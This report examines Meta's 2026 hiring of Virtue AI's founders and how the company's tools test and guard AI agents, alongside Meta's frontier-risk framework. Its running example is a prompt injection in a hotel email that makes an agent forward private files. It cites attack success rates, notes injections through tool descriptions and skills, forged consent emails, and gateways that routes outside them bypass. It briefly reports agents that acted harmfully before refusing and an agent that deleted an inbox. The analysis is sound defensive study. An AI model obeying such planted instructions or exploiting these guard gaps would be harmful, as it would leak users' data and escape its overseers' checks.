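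If such promises are not kept, users of open-source software can keep the version they have, and other programmers can continue to develop it. Virtue AI's customers had less protection. The company advertised its attack methods as proprietary, with more than 100 strategies for attacking agents in the January release alone, so customers needed Virtue AI to keep the methods up to date.

Meta is not known to have promised Virtue AI's customers anything. The passage Axios quoted from its internal post was about keeping Meta's own products safe. The difference from OpenAI probably has a lot to do with how the two deals worked. OpenAI was buying a company along with its product and customers, so it had to say what would happen to them. As far as anyone has reported, Meta had only hired people, and any duty to Uber or AllianceBernstein stayed with Virtue AI. That left those customers relying on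 a company whose chief executive, and an unknown share of its engineers, had gone to work for Meta.

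## The job the team was given and whom it reported to

Only one sentence of Meta's June memo about the team's purpose is public. In that sentence, which Axios quoted, Meta said it was "foundational" to keep its AI systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" because it was shipping AI products to billions of people and building "increasingly capable agents". That could describe the work of almost anyone in AI safety at Meta. Axios also reported which managers Meta chose for the team, and that choice gives a better idea of what the company had in mind.

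### Friedman's unit and FAIR

Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, on the product side of MSL, and Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus at FAIR, the research lab. Axios did not say who would manage the other employees who moved. Many of them had presumably built Virtue AI's products under Li, so they probably followed Li into Friedman's unit.

Song became vice president of AI research. *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, an article by the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart that Wallstreetcn reprinted, reported that Song announced the move that Thursday and would answer directly to Friedman. Four days later, Hale (2026) gave the same job title in *The goal is not to replace humans*, on the technology site TechRadar.

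The title doesn't mention security, and most of Hale's article wasn't about security either. Song told readers that the next frontier was AI agents that are "economically valuable", and that many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, were irrelevant while companies struggled to show that AI paid for itself. The remarks fit Agents' Last Exam, a project that Song's Berkeley group had released shortly before. Machine Heart described it as measuring whether agents can complete economically valuable work across many fields. The group had used it to test Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others. Part of Song's job may therefore have been to measure how useful Meta's agents were, though no source reports this.

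Song is nonetheless known for security research. Machine Heart called Song the most cited computer security researcher in the world and singled out a 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis, a technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a running program to see whether it reaches a place where it could do damage. A defence for the travel agent that reads a hotel's email could similarly mark the hotel's text as untrusted and check whether it affects an outgoing message. This is harder with a language model, which mixes everything it reads, so the influence of any one piece of text can't be traced cleanly.

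Koyejo's research suits a post at FAIR. According to Stanford University, Koyejo's lab works on the theory of measurement for trustworthy AI, including how to evaluate AI systems and hold algorithms accountable. Suppose an agent resists 198 of 200 malicious emails in a test. Calling it 99% safe is right only if the 200 emails resemble what attackers will send, and an attacker who finds one of the two that worked can send it to a million people. Working out what such a score means is slow research, and the answer would be useful to every product team at Meta.

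### Who already worked on safety at MSL

MSL already had a director of safety and alignment when the Virtue AI group joined. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* identifies the director as Yue, a former vice president of research at Scale AI, Wang's old company. IQ.wiki is a weak source, but this report relies on it for little beyond the director's name and career.

Yue had also had to scramble to stop an AI agent from deleting Yue's own inbox, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete…*, which called it a "rookie mistake". It is a little unfair to judge Meta's safety work by this incident, since anybody can misconfigure a new tool. But no attacker was involved, so defences against malicious emails alone would not have prevented the damage.

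By March 2026 Meta was also recruiting for a Safety Alignment team inside MSL. The job ad, *AI Research Scientist*, describes the work as inventing and testing alignment techniques, assembling training data, and fine-tuning language models (training them further on chosen examples) to follow Meta's safety policies. This is mostly work on the model itself, whereas Virtue AI had specialised in attacking finished systems and adding checks around them. The two groups could have complemented each other well, but no published account explains how Meta meant to divide the work.

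Agent security was not new to Meta either. On 31 October 2025 it published Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a guideline for limiting the damage from prompt injection. The rule concerns three abilities:

- reading material that an outsider could have written
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or sending information out

An agent should have at most two of these in one session unless somebody supervises it, for instance by approving its actions. The travel agent has all three because it reads the hotel's email, can open the traveller's mailbox and can send messages. If it can't send messages, the hidden instruction can still misdirect it but can't make it forward the mail. Meta wrote that following the rule reduces the severity of risks "deterministically", meaning the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack.

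But a personal agent is useful largely because it has all three abilities. A traveller who has to approve every step of a hotel booking gains little from using one. If Meta wanted agents to do more with less supervision, it needed other ways to catch bad actions, and Virtue AI had been selling something close to that.

### What the new team could decide

Neither Friedman's unit nor FAIR was in charge of developing Meta's main language models. That was the work of TBD Lab, under Wang. The three founders' influence over a release therefore probably depended a great deal on persuading other people. (This follows from the layout of MSL; no document about the team's powers is public.)

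Li and Song were in the better position. With Friedman's support, they could have changed which accounts an agent could open in a Meta product, when it had to ask the user, and what a guardrail would block. They could also have pressed Friedman to hold back a feature. But if they found the underlying model too easy to trick, they would have needed TBD Lab to train it differently. Product teams can often work around a weak model with extra checks, but each check adds some delay and blocks some harmless actions.

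Koyejo, at FAIR, was further from decisions about releasing models. A FAIR researcher can design a better test and show that a model fails it, but Fergus, who ran the lab, had no obvious power to stop Friedman's or Wang's people from releasing something. Meta also had a separate framework for deciding whether a model's frontier risk was too great for release, and no source mentions a role for the Virtue AI group in that decision.

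People can achieve more informally than an organisation chart suggests. A vice president who shows Friedman a working attack that makes an unreleased agent send somebody's private messages to an outside address has a strong argument for delaying the release, whatever the formal rules are. But the reporting arrangement made joint work harder. If all three founders agreed on a problem and their managers did not, the disagreement would have had to go up to Wang.

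### Product safety, agent security or frontier risk

Published evidence supports three descriptions of the team's job to different degrees. The descriptions overlap, because one red team can test a product, an agent and a model, but each would have meant different daily work.

The evidence best supports agent security as the team's job. Meta mentioned agents in its memo, and Axios, working from a Meta document, wrote that Meta wanted to strengthen its security efforts around them. Leiphone, whose account follows the team's point of view, reported that Meta's plans for personalized agents made Li and the team seriously consider the move. The two accounts agree, though they come from different sides of the deal. The team's products and its place under Friedman also fit a role in agent security. But nobody has published an assignment, such as a named product that the team was to protect.

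Leiphone comes closest to a job description in its list of what a safety system must establish about an agent that acts for a user: the context, whom the agent is acting for, whether it has permission, whether it should ask before acting, and whether somebody can trace the action afterwards. For the trip to Lisbon, that means checking that the traveller asked for a hotel, that the price is within a limit, and that a record exists in case the booking turns out to be wrong. A single step can look harmless in such a check, but Li worried, according to Leiphone, that an agent might read a file, call a tool and change a setting, each for a plausible reason, and that together these steps might leak data or destroy something.

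The evidence for a broader job in product safety is decent but less specific. The memo covers all of the AI products Meta ships to billions of people, and the word "reliable" suggests Meta also cared about ordinary mistakes. Leiphone reported that Meta was interested from the start in the team's general abilities, including model safety and governance, rather than in one product. Social Media Today expected the hires to improve Meta's internal testing, but its article retells the Axios report and adds no information from Meta. The main reason to doubt the broader job is that MSL already had a team for training models to follow its safety policies.

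The evidence that the Virtue AI team's job included frontier risk is weak. The phrase comes from October, when Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Gold that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. Stone was describing what the division would keep doing without the team. "Remained" implies that MSL was already working on frontier risk, but the team may not have been involved. The sentence of the June memo that Axios quoted doesn't mention frontier risk, though the rest of the memo may have.

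Some of the team's experience would have been useful for such work. Virtue AI had evaluated models and agents with leading labs, and Koyejo studied how to evaluate AI. According to Leiphone, Li thought that tests of frontier models would have to put them in complicated situations with goals and tools, and that tests of their hacking ability would become more important. These are reasons Meta could have given the team a frontier-risk job, but they aren't evidence that it did.

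### Export controls and the coming personal agent

The hires became public during a confrontation between the US government and Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's…* (2026). Social Media Today described the order as a restriction on supplying the models to foreign nationals. Americans lost access too, possibly because an AI company can't easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic said the government was worried that people would use the models for cyberattacks.

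Anthropic did not restore the models until 1 July, and when Axios reported Meta's hires on 25 June, it was still unclear when it would do so. Axios presented the recruitment as a response to the safety concerns that followed the release and withdrawal, and said AI labs were putting more effort into agent security as scrutiny grew over which models the White House might pull, and why. OpenAI had expanded access to its cybersecurity tools the same week without similar trouble, so a company in Meta's position would have found it hard to predict what the government would object to.

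Machine Heart went further, arguing that Meta wanted to put AI in front of billions of people while continuing to release open models, so it had to convince regulators and the public that its models could resist malicious use. This is a sensible account of Meta's interests, since a company that can show how its safeguards performed under serious attack is in a better position if officials start asking questions. But the link to the hiring is the journalists' interpretation, and neither Axios nor the outlets that followed it quoted anyone at Meta making that link.

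The dates also make it unlikely that the order started the deal. Only 13 days passed between the withdrawal and the Axios report, which is very little time for Meta to go from customer to employer and for the team to debate the offer. The confrontation could have made both sides hurry or made Meta more willing to meet the team's terms, or it may only have made the hires look more topical.

The officials behind the order feared that someone would use a capable model to break into other people's systems, while the main threat to a personal agent is that somebody will take control of it. Red teaming can help with both, because testers can try to get past a model's refusal to write an attack and can also hide instructions in an email. But a guardrail that stops an agent from leaking its owner's messages does little to stop an owner who wants help with hacking.

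Meta's product plans explain the timing better, since the launch of Muse, its personal agent, was less than eleven weeks away. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that each agent runs on its own virtual machine, which also holds the user's data. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. If an attacker took over one user's agent, this separation should make it much harder to reach another user's data.

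It would not protect the first user, though. Inside its own machine, the agent still has that person's data and connected accounts, so a hidden instruction could still make it send the wrong email. Catching that requires checking the action itself, a kind of work the Virtue AI team knew well. Meta had probably settled on the virtual machines before the team arrived, since they are a basic part of the design. The team would have had more time to test the agent and adjust its guardrails than to redesign it, but nobody has reported what the team contributed to the launch.

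### What the team weighed

Before accepting Meta's offer, the team discussed research freedom, staying together, its duties to customers and, above all, its influence over core systems. The reporting lines show roughly how far Meta met these concerns, at least on paper, except for the duties to customers.

Meta gave Song a research title and put Koyejo in a research lab. But Li and Song joined the part of MSL that had products to ship, where launch dates can easily limit research freedom by taking priority over long studies. University researchers usually expect to publish what they find, including faults that a company might prefer to keep quiet, and no source says what Meta promised the recruits about publishing.

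The team stayed only partly together. Three founders moved at the same time but reported to two managers with different priorities, and Guestrin was not listed as joining. The split may have mattered less to the engineers if most of them stayed with Li.

How much influence the team could have depends on which systems count as core. Friedman's unit was about as central as the team could get for work on personal agents, and Li's view that safety has to enter early, in the design of permissions and tools, is a good argument for working there. But TBD Lab was the centre of work on the models themselves, and the team was outside it. The team still saw its place in the organisation as a reason to choose Meta, which suggests that Li cared more about agents than about model training, or expected Friedman's support to be enough.

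The work would also have shifted from companies' agents to consumers' agents. Li often compares a company's agents to "digital employees", who need an introduction to the job, limited permissions, supervision and a way to end their access when they leave. At a bank, a security department can write those rules and read the logs. A person who installs Muse to book a holiday has no such department and will probably accept the default settings, so Meta would have to choose sensible limits in advance for millions of people with very different mailboxes.

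## How the team's tools test and guard AI agents

Virtue AI sold tools that attack an AI agent before release and tools that check its behaviour afterwards, most of them part of AgentSuite. Nobody has reported which of these methods the team used at Meta, but the products and the research behind them are the best guide to the recruits' expertise.

Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon asks a personal agent to read the hotel's latest email and confirm the arrival time. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward private files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it will have opened the email, searched the traveller's documents, attached a passport scan and a bank statement to a new message, and sent it. The traveller has permitted all four kinds of action, since booking a trip can involve sending documents to a hotel.

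Six Virtue AI tools could help to prevent this, roughly in the following order:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| VirtueRed | A model, application or agent, and a list of risks | A report of the attacks that worked |
| Agent ForgingGround | An agent, running in simulated workplace software | A record of what the agent did under attack |
| MCPGuard | The code and descriptions of the agent's tools | A list of flaws and hidden instructions |
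| VirtueGuard | A piece of text, image, audio, video or code | A safe or unsafe label and the type of risk |
| ActionGuard | The agent's actions so far and its next one | An alert or a block |
| Unified Agent Gateway | Every request from the agent to a tool | A permitted or blocked request, and a log entry |

### Attacks before release

Virtue AI traces its testing work to *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *DecodingTrust* covered eight areas: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness to unusual or hostile input. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. Both models are long out of date, but this possible explanation still matters for agents. Following instructions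 well makes an agent more useful to the traveller, but also to the attacker if the agent can't tell who is giving the instructions.

VirtueRed automates this kind of testing. In April 2025 Virtue AI described it as algorithmic rather than human red teaming, with over 320 risk categories. By early 2026 the company was advertising more than 1,000 categories and 100 attack algorithms, according to Techzine's *Virtue AI builds red team dream team for agentic AI lifecyle*. These are the company's own figures, and the growth in categories is hard to interpret because splitting "privacy leakage" into ten narrower risks, for example, would add nine categories but no new tests.

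Developers can connect the tests to their software release system to flag flaws before an update goes out. SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI debuts AgentSuite platform to help enterprises secure AI agents* (2026) reported that AgentSuite also flags agents that fail to do their jobs because their guardrails are too strict.

For the Lisbon trip, VirtueRed could test the agent on many versions of the hotel's email and report which ones it followed. The report covers only the attacks in VirtueRed's library and the agent as it was when tested. Switching the agent to a new model or connecting it to a calendar can make the results out of date.

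Testers also need to run such attacks outside real accounts, where an agent could delete files or send money. Virtue AI added a test environment for this, Agent ForgingGround, in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Virtue AI brings continuous stress testing to enterprise AI agents* (2026) reported that the company built its simulated services from scratch instead of connecting to the live ones. After an attack, the test checks the simulated software to see whether the passport scan reached the attacker's mailbox. This is more reliable than the agent's own report, since an agent can say it refused after sending the file. Testers can then reset the environment, fix the agent and run the same attack again.

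Virtue AI's counts of its attack algorithms also vary. In March, Virtue AI (2026) said its built-in attacker had more than 1,000 algorithms, but a June copy of its website again listed "100+". Somebody may have confused algorithms with risk categories, or the company may have counted differently.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Li, Song and Koyejo co-wrote, came out two months after the launch and probably describes the research version of Agent ForgingGround. No source states that the two systems are the same, but both have more than 50 environments, including many of the same services, and the June website has the same division into 14 fields of work as DTap.

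DTap has its own attacking agent. It receives a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside account, and attacks a practice target, an agent running GPT-5.1. A program checks whether the attack achieved the goal. If it didn't, the attacker gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, up to ten times. The researchers then picked good attacks from the successful ones and ran them on other agents. The full benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks and 2,806 ordinary tasks, which test whether an agent is still useful.

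Almost all agents refused when the researchers simply asked for the harmful outcome, but the prepared attacks succeeded far more often. The table gives the success rates for attacks in which a third party planted the instruction, as in the hotel email, and for attacks by the user.

| Agent software and model | Planted by a third party | Attack by the user | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
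| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

These success rates are better for comparing agents than for estimating the odds that a random malicious email will work, because every attack had already beaten a similar agent. In the two GPT-5.2 rows, changing the software around the model cut the success of planted instructions from 46.7% to 35.6% and lowered usefulness by only two points. This is evidence that Li and Song could have done useful work from Friedman's product unit without retraining the models.

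Testing of this quality is slow; DTap took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months. The platform is open source, so the team could have used it at Meta from the first day, though nobody has reported that they did.

### Checking the agent's tools

Agents often connect to outside tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads each tool's description to learn what the tool does. A dishonest supplier can put an instruction in that description, and the agent may treat it as part of its own setup.

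MCPGuard scans these descriptions for hidden instructions and the tools' code for known types of security flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents*. DTap's results suggest these scans are worth doing. Against Google's agent software, planted instructions worked 26.7% of the time when placed in ordinary data such as emails, 63.4% in tools and 83.3% in skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job.

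But MCPGuard would find nothing wrong before the Lisbon trip, because the mailbox tool does open mail and the file tool does find files. The bad instruction arrives later, in an email that both tools handle as their makers intended.

Tools that pass inspection separately can also be dangerous together. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested this with agent skills in a closed environment. Skills that showed almost no risk alone let attackers succeed more than 33% of the time when combined. When one skill vouched for another, most of the models installed the harmful one more than 83% of the time. Inspecting each skill alone is "structurally insufficient", according to the study. Scanning still helps remove openly malicious tools, but a clean scan doesn't mean the agent is safe to run.

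### Filtering what goes in and out

VirtueGuard is a family of filters that run while an AI system is in use. For each message, the text filter returns a label, the type of risk, a confidence score and a short explanation. Other versions handle images, video and audio, and CodeGuard looks for security flaws in AI-written code.

Customers can add their own rules with PolicyGuard, which Virtue AI launched in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Virtue AI PolicyGuard turns AI policies into enforceable runtime guardrails* (2026), the customer uploads a policy document or writes a few sentences, and the software turns them into checks on text, tool calls and whole workflows. A bank could require approval before any customer document leaves the bank. The weak point is the translation from policy to checks, because a rule about "sensitive documents" won't protect a passport scan that the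 software doesn't classify as sensitive.

A filter can act at two points to stop the agent from forwarding the files. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which would check the hotel's email, from output guardrails, which would check the agent's reply and its use of tools. VirtueGuard is used, among other things, to detect hidden instructions. ServiceNow uses the text filter to detect two things, prompt injection and offensive content, according to its *Now Assist Guardian Model Card*.

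Both checks are difficult because people routinely ask each other to send files. This request is malicious because it appears in the hotel's email, is hidden from the traveller and has nothing to do with an arrival time. A filter that receives only the email's text lacks part of that information. Checking the outgoing message poses the same problem, since a small guesthouse with an unfamiliar address might have asked for a passport scan.

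Virtue AI advertised the filters mainly on speed. In April 2025 it called them "over 30 times faster" than alternatives it did not name, with 40–50% better performance. Together AI, which offered the text filter to its own customers, was more specific in its announcement, *VirtueGuard* (2025). It gave a response time of 8 milliseconds, against more than 400 for large cloud providers, and an F1 score of 89%, against 81% for Microsoft's Azure and 76% for Amazon's Bedrock. F1 combines how much unsafe material a filter catches with what share of its alarms are correct. The announcement doesn't name the test data, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

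### Following a chain of actions

A check that looked at the agent's four actions one at a time would probably approve them all, because the traveller asked it to open the email, and it searches documents, adds attachments and sends messages every week. To detect the theft, a check must connect the outgoing files with the hotel's email and compare both with the original request, which was to confirm an arrival time.

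Virtue AI's tool for this, ActionGuard, follows the agent's prompts, tool calls and changes to memory, according to CyberSecTools' *VirtueGuard*. In January 2026 the company said that ActionGuard alerted users to unsafe actions, and by June it said on its website that the tool blocked them "before they fire". The difference matters to the traveller, because an alert may come only after the passport scan has gone. DTap found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action first and refused it afterwards, possibly because they sent several tool requests at once.

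Virtue AI has not published how ActionGuard works internally. The closest research is *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), which describes a separate agent that checks another agent's actions against written rules. *guardscope* (2026) lists ShieldAgent among the guardrails that reason about a sequence of actions.

Before it guards an agent, ShieldAgent uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, split vague ones into statements that are either true or false, and group them by the action they concern. It then learns a weight for each rule from examples, because treating every rule as absolute can cause too many false alarms. When the protected agent is about to send an email, for example, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules about sending email. It searches the agent's history and current screen to find which statements are true, and runs a program that checks each rule.

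For the final decision, it compares a world in which the agent takes the action with one in which it doesn't. The probability of each is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the rules that hold in that world. ShieldAgent allows the action only if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that its operator sets. Suppose that a single rule applies, that private documents may go to an outside address only with the user's approval, and that its weight is 2. Sending the files breaks the rule, so that world scores e⁰ = 1. Not sending them keeps it, which scores e² ≈ 7.4. Dividing each score by their total gives probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so with a threshold of zero ShieldAgent blocks the message. If the traveller had approved, both worlds would keep the rule, the difference would be zero and the message would go out. (The rule and its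 weight are invented for this example.)

Getting the facts right is harder for ShieldAgent than doing the arithmetic. One of DTap's test attacks used forged emails to make it look as if the user had agreed. A guard that searches the mailbox for approval could mistake such emails for real consent, so asking the traveller directly is safer.

The researchers built their own test of the system from 960 instructions for agents on six websites, attacking an agent until they had 3,110 runs in which it broke a rule. ShieldAgent judged about 91% of cases correctly, compared with roughly 75% for GPT-4o when they simply gave it the whole policy. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules, and 4.8% of its judgements on safe runs were false alarms. It also beat the other methods on three benchmarks by other groups, though the researchers had to add policies and sample runs to those first.

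The results were weaker when ShieldAgent worked alongside an agent in real time. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, the agent followed the policies in 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a guard. With ShieldAgent, this rose to 50.7%, so about half of the completed tasks still broke a policy. ShieldAgent also needed 31 to 34 seconds per case.

That is far too slow for the Unified Agent Gateway, which the company says adds less than 10 milliseconds. Either ActionGuard is much simpler than ShieldAgent, or it runs the careful checks on only a few risky actions. The gateway also protects only what goes through it. If the traveller's agent could upload files through a web browser not connected to the gateway, the company's policy would have no effect on those uploads.

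Research on agent guardrails in 2026 supports checking an agent's whole chain of actions, but the methods are still far from solving the problem. *SciTrace* (2026) examined scientific research agents and collected runs that were unsafe as a whole even though a monitor had approved every tool call. A check on the full sequence caught 78.8% of them, but only 64.3% in information science. GPT-4o labelled which runs were unsafe, so these figures depend on its labels. *StepGuard* (2026) reviewed 268 unsafe cases that its own guard had missed and attributed 47 of them (17.5%) to risks that build up over several steps.

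In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail that intervened while agents were working rescued only 19.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, partly because stronger models often failed by leaving out a necessary tool call, which is hard to fix by blocking actions. A guard's accuracy also depends heavily on the model behind it. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tested guards for agents that operate a computer, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly 20 percentage points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

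There is a good case for relying less on a model's judgement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that safety training makes a bad action less likely but can't rule it out, and recommends fixed rules enforced by ordinary software. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes one such rule, that a chain of tools may do only what every tool's policy allows. If the document tool may share files only with their owner, then no chain that starts there can end with an email to a stranger, even if nobody notices the hidden instruction. But the rule also stops the agent from sending a passport scan to the guesthouse at the traveller's request, unless there is a way to approve exceptions. Meta's own Rule of Two likewise protects against hidden instructions that go unnoticed, with much the same drawback.

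Delay is another reason not to check everything with a model. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) warns that the delay from checking after every tool call adds up over a long task, and instead judges the whole run just before the agent replies to the user. This works well for stopping a harmful answer, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending out a stolen file during the run.

### What false alarms would cost

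Virtue AI itself tracked false alarms as well as blocked attacks, according to Leiphone. A false alarm rate that sounds tiny can be a serious problem for a consumer product. Assume that a personal agent has 10 million users, that it takes 20 actions a day for each of them, and that a guard checks every action and wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones:

10,000,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 200,000 wrongly stopped actions a day

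These are round numbers for illustration, not figures from Meta. At this rate, one user would get a false alarm about every 50 days, which is tolerable if the agent only asks for confirmation but worse if it silently fails to confirm a hotel room.

Almost all alarms would be false. Suppose one action in 100,000 is a real attack, which makes 2,000 a day, and the guard catches 90% of them. It then stops 1,800 attacks and misses 200, but it also stops about 200,000 harmless actions, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Users who have learned this will tend to click "allow" without reading, even when the message contains their passport scan.

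The assumed rate of 0.1% is also optimistic compared with published results. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* had a rate of 0.5%, which would mean a million wrong stops a day. Together AI gave VirtueGuard's rate as 5.8%, which would mean 11.6 million. Neither figure applies directly to everyday use, because test sets tend to contain more borderline cases, and VirtueGuard's rate comes from a content filter rather than a check on actions. Still, to reach 0.1%, a guard would have to do much better on ordinary actions than these two did in tests.

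The guard in *StepGuard* raised 307 false alarms. In 79 of them, the agent had met something suspicious and dealt with it safely. The guard might likewise stop an agent that read the hidden instruction in the hotel email, ignored it and confirmed the arrival time.

Checking fewer actions would reduce the number of wrong stops. If only one action in 20 sends something out, spends money or deletes data, and the guard checks only those, the 200,000 wrong stops become 10,000. Somebody then has to decide which actions are harmless enough to skip. Searching the traveller's documents would probably be one of them, so the guard would have to recognise the theft at the moment of sending.

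### Independent tests

No independent test of VirtueGuard, ActionGuard or the gateway has surfaced. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made with the chip company Nvidia, tested guardrail models on 7,232 prompts. It included Meta's Llama Guard but nothing from Virtue AI. It used only single text prompts, with no tool calls, and lists agents first among the things future tests should cover.

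*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* is larger, with 14 models and 79,331 samples, but it leaves out commercial products like VirtueGuard. The best model caught 83.97% of the harmful content and was smaller than some of the models it beat, so it is at least plausible that a small, fast filter like Virtue AI's could also work well.

ServiceNow put the VirtueGuard text filter into its own product, but ran it together with gpt-oss-120b, a much more general model from OpenAI. It evidently found the filter useful but did not want to depend on it alone. By June 2026, Together AI's page for *VirtueGuard Text Lite* listed the filter as unavailable on the company's standard pay-as-you-go service, without giving a reason.

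ActionGuard would need a different kind of test. *ATBench* (2026) comes closer because it tests guards on complete runs, including all the tool calls. But it labels only the run as a whole, so a guard could get full credit for recognising the theft after the files had gone. DTap would be more suitable because its simulated mailboxes show whether anything arrived. Its published results cover agents with their built-in protections, but Chen and colleagues did not report how the same agents performed with Virtue AI's guardrails switched on.

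## How Meta assesses frontier risk and what the team could add

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, sets out how the company decides whether a new model is too dangerous to release. It covers only frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable models, and not smaller harms such as a personal agent leaking one traveller's passport scan. Most of Virtue AI's products dealt with these smaller harms, so the team's value in assessing frontier risk depended on how far the same skills would help against much larger dangers.

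### From a feared outcome to a test

The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system with real influence on the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

In each area, Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent. An outcome qualifies if Meta can trace a plausible path to it, the harm would be catastrophic, nobody could cause it today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or beyond repair. Harms that build up slowly can also be serious, but Meta handles them through other processes. For loss of control, the outcomes are that Meta can no longer test a model reliably before release, or can no longer monitor it afterwards.

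Meta's staff and outside specialists then work out threat scenarios, which describe how a model could help cause an outcome. One cyber outcome, for example, is that AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or large financial losses. In the matching scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply. So Meta has to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

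The tests for this have two stages. The first uses capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten independent tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and can stop there. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and holds back the release until it has run harder tests.

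Ten tries make the 75% mark easier to reach than it sounds. If a model had a 13% chance of solving each challenge in a single try, its chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

so a model that fails about seven times out of eight would still go on to the second stage. This is sensible for a first check, because a false alarm only costs more testing.

In the second stage, the model might have to break into a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or write a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. Meta gives one success at either task as an example of what would make the risk high.

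Meta rates a model high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It rates the risk critical if merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or if its release would uniquely make a scenario possible and no safeguard could prevent that. Meta assigns the rating before it adds safeguards, and gives the model the kind of tools a realistic attacker would have.

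Meta can release a model rated high risk once it has added safeguards and shown that they reduce the remaining risk to moderate. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and restricting access. Meta must also tighten security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

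Meta gives an example of acceptable results on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use standard tricks to get around its refusals. The second threshold is low, because a system could meet it while giving unsafe answers to up to three questions in five. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them where the risk is greater.

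### What changed from the 2025 version

Meta's first version, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, followed from safety commitments Meta had signed in May 2024. It did not include loss of control. It also set a higher bar for concern by requiring that a model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that made an attack much easier without being indispensable might not have counted.

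But Meta has softened the consequences of a bad rating. According to the change log, the measure for a critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta gives no reason for these changes in the log, although it promises in the same document to justify changes there.

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2025 version of the framework, called the cyber thresholds "very high" and Meta's commitment "very high-level". The 2026 version improves on both by lowering the bar for concern and setting some numerical limits. The criticism of the commitment still partly applies, because Meta decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient and has no fixed set of tests for every model.

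### Who decides on release

The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk decide whether to release a model. They rate its risk before safeguards. After research or product teams review the remaining risk, either official can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. But elsewhere in the framework, Meta requires the chief AI officer's approval, so the director probably can't release a model alone. Meta's board has general oversight, and employees can report breaches anonymously.

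Wang was chief AI officer and also led TBD Lab, which builds the models. The director works under the chief AI officer's supervision. Wang therefore had the final say, and he had strong reasons to want a model released, though he would also have taken much of the blame if it did serious harm. Neither Friedman nor Fergus has a formal role in the decision. Li, Song and Koyejo could still have presented evidence during reviews by research and product teams.

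### Muse Spark in April 2026

Meta announced the new framework on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on Muse Spark, MSL's first model. The published copy of that report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April. The report covers the model as Meta used it in its chatbot, Meta AI.

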